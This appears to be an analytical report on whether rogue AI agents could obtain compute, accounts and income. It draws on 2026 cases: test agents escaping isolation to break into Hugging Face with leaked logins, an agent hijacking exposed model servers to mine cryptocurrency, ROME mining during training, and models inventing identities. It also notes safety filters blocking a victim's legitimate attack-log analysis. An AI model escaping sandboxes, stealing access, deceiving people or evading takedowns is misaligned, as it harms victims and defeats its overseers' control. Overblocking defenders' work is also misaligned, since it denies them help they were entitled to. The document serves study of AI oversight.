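Researchers supplied most of the accounts and machines in the tests. In real incidents, agents have used leaked logins, hijacked servers and invented identities without having to pass an identity check. But in all the well-documented cases, somebody else, either an AI company or the victim of a theft, paid to run the model.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

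In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, on exercises in breaking into software. The company had tried to isolate the agents from the internet, but on 8 July some of them got online through a flaw in an internal server that supplied software packages. By 13 July they had broken into Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories, according to a technical report by OpenAI.

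About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a review by outside researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. Many of the agents had impossible exercises, so they looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI concluded that they were searching for solutions and METR thought they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so on either account they were not trying to make money.

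The agents borrowed or stole everything they used. The models ran on OpenAI's machines throughout. The agents used logins that other people had accidentally exposed online, including 14 for Hugging Face that one agent found in a public dataset and shared with the rest. The Decoder reports that the agents also got into four accounts at four other services, two of which gave them read-only access.

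The agents took over an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base outside OpenAI to relay traffic and launch parts of the attack. Modal said the agents had not compromised its own platform. Because the application belonged to an existing customer, a check on new customers would not have stopped them.

The agents also passed instructions and stolen files through public websites, including Hugging Face itself, so a registrar would have had no domain to suspend. OpenAI's timeline lists no purchases, bank accounts or companies. The case is therefore good evidence about computing power, accounts and network addresses, but not about payment or legal identity.

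OpenAI had switched off some of its safeguards for the tests. It later found that adding the software and instructions from its commercial products could make the models over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. That is reassuring about the models OpenAI's ordinary customers use, but a rogue operation running its own model would have no reason to add that software or those instructions.

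### What cutting the agents off achieved

OpenAI had cut off some agents before the attack on Hugging Face began. On 5 July, after heavy activity made the package server unavailable, OpenAI took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It brought a rebuilt server online early on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet, through a different flaw, at 00:06 on 8 July, about a day at most after the tests resumed. By comparison, the booters that police seized in May 2023 took a median of 42 hours to return.

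OpenAI could have acted earlier. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to one of the tests but decided they didn't need to stop it. OpenAI shut the test down more than three weeks later. A gatekeeper with enough power to stop an agent may still misjudge what the agent is doing.

Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses in its systems, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI acknowledged that Hugging Face had stopped the activity on its own systems before the two companies' security teams made contact. But METR found that many of the agents' runs had ended early on 12 July, for reasons it could not establish. Some of the decline in activity may therefore have been unrelated to Hugging Face's defences.

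Hugging Face could protect itself, but it could not stop the agents from attacking somebody else because it did not know who was running them. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that it had reported the attack to law enforcement but had not identified the model. The connection emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about credentials that OpenAI had found in files left by its own agents. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. If a rogue operation committed such a crime, the company renting out the machines might have no reason to look for a connection and no such files to compare.

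Withdrawing the machines worked because the models had nowhere else to run. OpenAI blocked the test on 20 July. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of research models was shut down, and had locked away the weights. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version with little traffic. OpenAI owned every machine involved and still needed nine days to find everything. A host would probably have more trouble finding one customer's copies among thousands of other customers.

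Key material from the agents' earlier activity also remained usable after they were gone. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found it and used it to regain administrator access to the package server. These agents inherited the keys by accident, whereas the lineages that Qu and colleagues describe pass on their keys deliberately.

AI companies' safety filters slowed the response of the victim, Hugging Face. It first tried to analyse its record of more than 17,000 events with commercial models, but the filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Providers might allow such requests if identity checks showed that the customer was a security team.

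### An agent built to run on hijacked models

In October 2026, the security company Symantec described an AI agent that human attackers had built. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, reports that the agent looked for AI services their owners had left exposed and used them for its reasoning. Its instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without human approval, from scanning for targets to installing cryptocurrency miners and reinfecting machines that their owners had cleaned.

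Symantec captured these instructions with a decoy that imitated an unprotected AI service. The decoy did not execute the agent's tools, so the figure of 100,000 actions is a design limit rather than an observed count. The decoy also provides no evidence of how much the agent earned or how often it succeeded against real targets.

In theory, the design covers most of what a rogue operation needs. Stolen model access lets the agent run without its own account or paying for computing, and mining brings in money without a bank. The attackers still chose the goal and presumably controlled the wallet, so the agent was a criminal's tool. But they had little to do between starting it and collecting the money. If police arrested them, an agent already running could conceivably continue as long as it found models to hijack.

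Hijacking a model also reveals the agent's plans to whoever controls the server. On 12 June 2026, the security company Sysdig watched an attacker use a badly configured model server to run an automated hacking tool. The tool sent its full instructions with every request, so Sysdig could record the whole design. Buyers of resold model access take a similar risk, but they choose their supplier. An agent that uses any open server it finds may well pick one that a security company has set up to catch attackers.

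Suppose one in every 100 exposed AI services is a decoy. An agent that used 50 of them would have a 39% chance of picking at least one decoy, and an agent that used 100 would have a 63% chance. Ordinary takedowns increase this chance because an agent has to try new services each time its hosts cut it off.

### Unrequested mining at Alibaba

The experimental agent mentioned at the start, which mined cryptocurrency during training, was ROME. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by its developers, describes the case. The developers were training ROME with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from their training servers early one morning.

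The developers first suspected a badly configured network or an outside intruder. The alerts recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. When the developers compared the alert times with their own records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had opened a connection from an Alibaba Cloud server to an outside address, which could have let somebody control the server remotely. It had also used some of the GPUs to mine cryptocurrency. It had not been told to do either, and its tasks did not require it.

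ROME did not have to obtain anything to start mining, because its developers had already provided the GPUs, server and network connection. They report no earnings and do not identify the owner of any wallet. Their account therefore shows that an agent can begin a money-making activity without instructions, but not that it can keep the money or spend it on its own survival. The developers responded by adding examples of safe behaviour to the training data.

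The firewall detected the activity but did not identify its cause. Only the developers could connect the traffic to the agent, because they had a record of what the agent was doing at the time. A host that rents out a machine normally has no such record, but it could still shut the machine down because of the mining.

Cryptocurrency mining suits an operation without a legal identity because it needs no customers and pays into any wallet. But it probably pays badly. If mining earned much more than the rent of a GPU, people would rent more GPUs to mine with until rents rose to match, as may have happened in May 2026. An H200 that rents for $2 an hour would then earn no more than about $48 a day. At best, each stolen chip could pay the rent of one similar chip, and it could not run the model while mining.

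### Agents with their own wallets

Mined cryptocurrency also avoids one of the usual identity checks. In 2013 FinCEN, the US agency that fights money laundering, issued guidance that treats businesses that exchange or administer virtual currency as money transmitters, but not people who merely use it. A miner who spends what he has mined counts as a user. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cites the guidance as an example of how American regulation has adapted to cryptocurrency.

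That review, published in June 2026 by the academic consortium IC3, warns that combining AI agents with cryptocurrency and decentralised services could create "unstoppable autonomous agents". It lists them as a research challenge and calls for work to establish which threats are realistic. The warning is about a future danger and is not based on a known case. One of the review's editors, Ari Juels, made a related argument a year earlier in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, written with Bill Marino.

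The agent's wallet is much harder to stop than the agent. A public blockchain runs on many computers, and Bitcoin has had no major outage for over a decade. But every computer on the network repeats every calculation, so running a large language model there would be prohibitively expensive. The model therefore has to run on ordinary machines, which their owner can switch off.

Irreversible payments also make an agent's mistakes permanent. In an announcement by the University of Bern (2026), Juels calls AI a "soft" technology whose models nobody fully understands or can fully trust, and likens carelessly combining AI and cryptocurrency to "soldering Jell-O". A company can dispute a card payment that its agent makes to the wrong supplier, but a rogue operation that sends cryptocurrency to the wrong address, or to a thief, has probably lost it.

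Existing agents with wallets seem less independent than their promoters suggest. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* describes a study of more than 1,900 projects. Most platforms showed no clear evidence that their agents traded by themselves, although their associated tokens were together worth over $3 billion. Token holders lost $191.7 million in total, while the top 1% received 81.4% of the gains.

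That value reflects what investors would pay for the tokens, not what the agents earned. A rogue operation might also raise money by selling tokens, since people will evidently buy them because of a story about an AI. But a token sale needs publicity, which would also attract investigators.

According to Coin Insider, the IC3 review lists five popular ideas that are either false in their strong form or unsupported, including the claim that wallets make AI autonomous. A wallet lets an agent pay, but people may still have launched the agent, supplied its first money and kept a copy of the wallet's key.

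Even organisations designed to run on code often give a few people the power to block decisions. The members of a decentralised autonomous organisation vote on how to use a shared fund, and a program on a blockchain can carry out the result. But according to the review, these organisations often keep the fund in a wallet that several trusted people must sign for, and many have a council that can overturn votes. An agent that depended on such a fund could lose its income if a few people refused to sign.

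### Whether theft replaces the identity check

The three best-documented agents needed different things from outsiders.

| | Hugging Face intrusion | Agent described by Symantec | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Supplied by OpenAI | Hijacked, by design | Supplied by its developers |
| Accounts | Other people's leaked logins | Stolen keys and exposed services | Supplied by its developers |
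| Network addresses | A hijacked application and public websites | Hacked machines, by design | A connection out of the developers' server |
| Payment | None needed | Mining, by design | Mining, with no reported earnings |
| Legal identity | None needed | None needed | None needed |
| What ended it | Some runs ended, and both companies cut off access | No reported end | Its developers traced it and changed the training |

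AI agents avoided identity checks by stealing access wherever a login or an unsecured system was enough to get in. Services could ask for new proof of identity when activity on an account suddenly changes, or search the internet for their customers' exposed logins before an agent finds them.

Invented identities have also worked to some extent. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, models from Anthropic and OpenAI made up online identities and sent deceptive messages to open-source software maintainers, according to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*. A made-up name and a plausible history may be enough to join a software project, but a bank would also ask for an identity document.

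None of these agents opened a bank account, formed a company or signed a lease. They had no reason to try, so their success with stolen logins does not show that they could have. An operation that wanted a steady legal income would have to take at least some of these steps, but one that stole all its computing and mined or extorted cryptocurrency could perhaps avoid them all.

### How long stolen access lasted

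OpenAI's timeline makes it possible to estimate how long the agents could use what they had taken.

| Access | First recorded use (UTC) | Last recorded use (UTC) | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked application at Modal | 9 July, 08:30 | 12 July, 22:59 | 3.6 days |
| Leaked account used to store files | 9 July, 18:59 | 13 July | 3–4 days |
| Hugging Face's production systems | 11 July, 04:38 | 13 July, 00:54 | 1.8 days |

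In the earlier worked example, a theft of computing had to last 2.17 days on average to pay for the next one. Two of these three lasted longer. The agents' access may also have lasted longer than these figures show, because some agents stopped when their runs ended, not because they lost access. OpenAI found the leaked storage account only about a week after the agents last used it.

But the comparison overstates what the agents achieved, because the worked example assumed that the stolen machine could run the model. The application at Modal served as a relay, and the leaked account stored files. An operation that stole only this kind of access would still have to find and pay for GPUs elsewhere.

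Hugging Face was the most valuable target and the quickest to respond. It detected a weekend attack and has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day. The attack was also conspicuous because hundreds of agents targeted the company at once, so a less conspicuous theft might last much longer.

Leaked logins seem common enough that agents could replace ones they lost. Agents in OpenAI's training used an exposed Hugging Face login on 13 May and found six on 26 May, weeks before they found the 14. The logins' owners had apparently not noticed the leaks, so the logins had high Persistence, in Axelrod and Iliev's terms.

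### Who paid for the computing

No agent in these cases supported itself. OpenAI unknowingly paid for the attack on Hugging Face. Bollinger and colleagues estimate that a very active agent costs $75 a day. At that rate, the 700 agents in the attack would have cost $52,500 a day, and they earned nothing. ROME's developers also unknowingly paid for its mining. The agent that Symantec described was designed to make its victims pay, but its human operators had built it and given it a goal.

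This partly supports the view that a rogue operation is constrained by what it depends on. The agents got around several gatekeepers within days, so accounts and network addresses were weak barriers. The need for machines that could run the model was a much stronger barrier, because OpenAI could end its agents' activity on its own once it decided to. A rogue operation would have to find other machines before its host cut it off, and none of these agents is known to have tried.

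The agents may not have tried to obtain computing because they already had it for free and their tasks did not depend on surviving a shutdown. Agents that could write their own attacks on a well-defended company might do better at obtaining computing if that were their goal. The intrusion shows more technical skill than the earlier tests did, but it does not show that the agents could earn enough money to support themselves.

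### Cases that nobody caught

All these cases are public because somebody noticed them. Mining, mass scanning and attacks on large companies attract attention. An operation that rented a server through a nominee and did passable freelance work would look like an ordinary customer to its host, and would not appear in any incident report until something went wrong.

AI companies are also over-represented, because they record what their agents do and can compare the records with security alerts. Security companies are well placed to find agents that break into their customers' systems, but not agents that pay for their own systems. For example, Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) draws on more than 625,000 customer organisations and describes an attacker who used about a dozen AI agents to write and test malware inside one customer's network.

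Some incidents involving AI agents may already be misclassified. ROME's developers first suspected an outside intruder, and Hugging Face could not identify the model that attacked it until OpenAI got in touch. If a rogue operation had committed the same crime, investigators might have attributed it to an unknown hacker.

The absence of a known self-supporting operation is still some evidence that there aren't many. If each operation had an independent 10% chance of being found, correctly identified and publicised, there would be a 12% chance that none of 20 had become public, and a 59% chance that none of five had. The 10% figure is invented, but at that rate a large population would probably have come to light by now, while a handful could easily have escaped notice.
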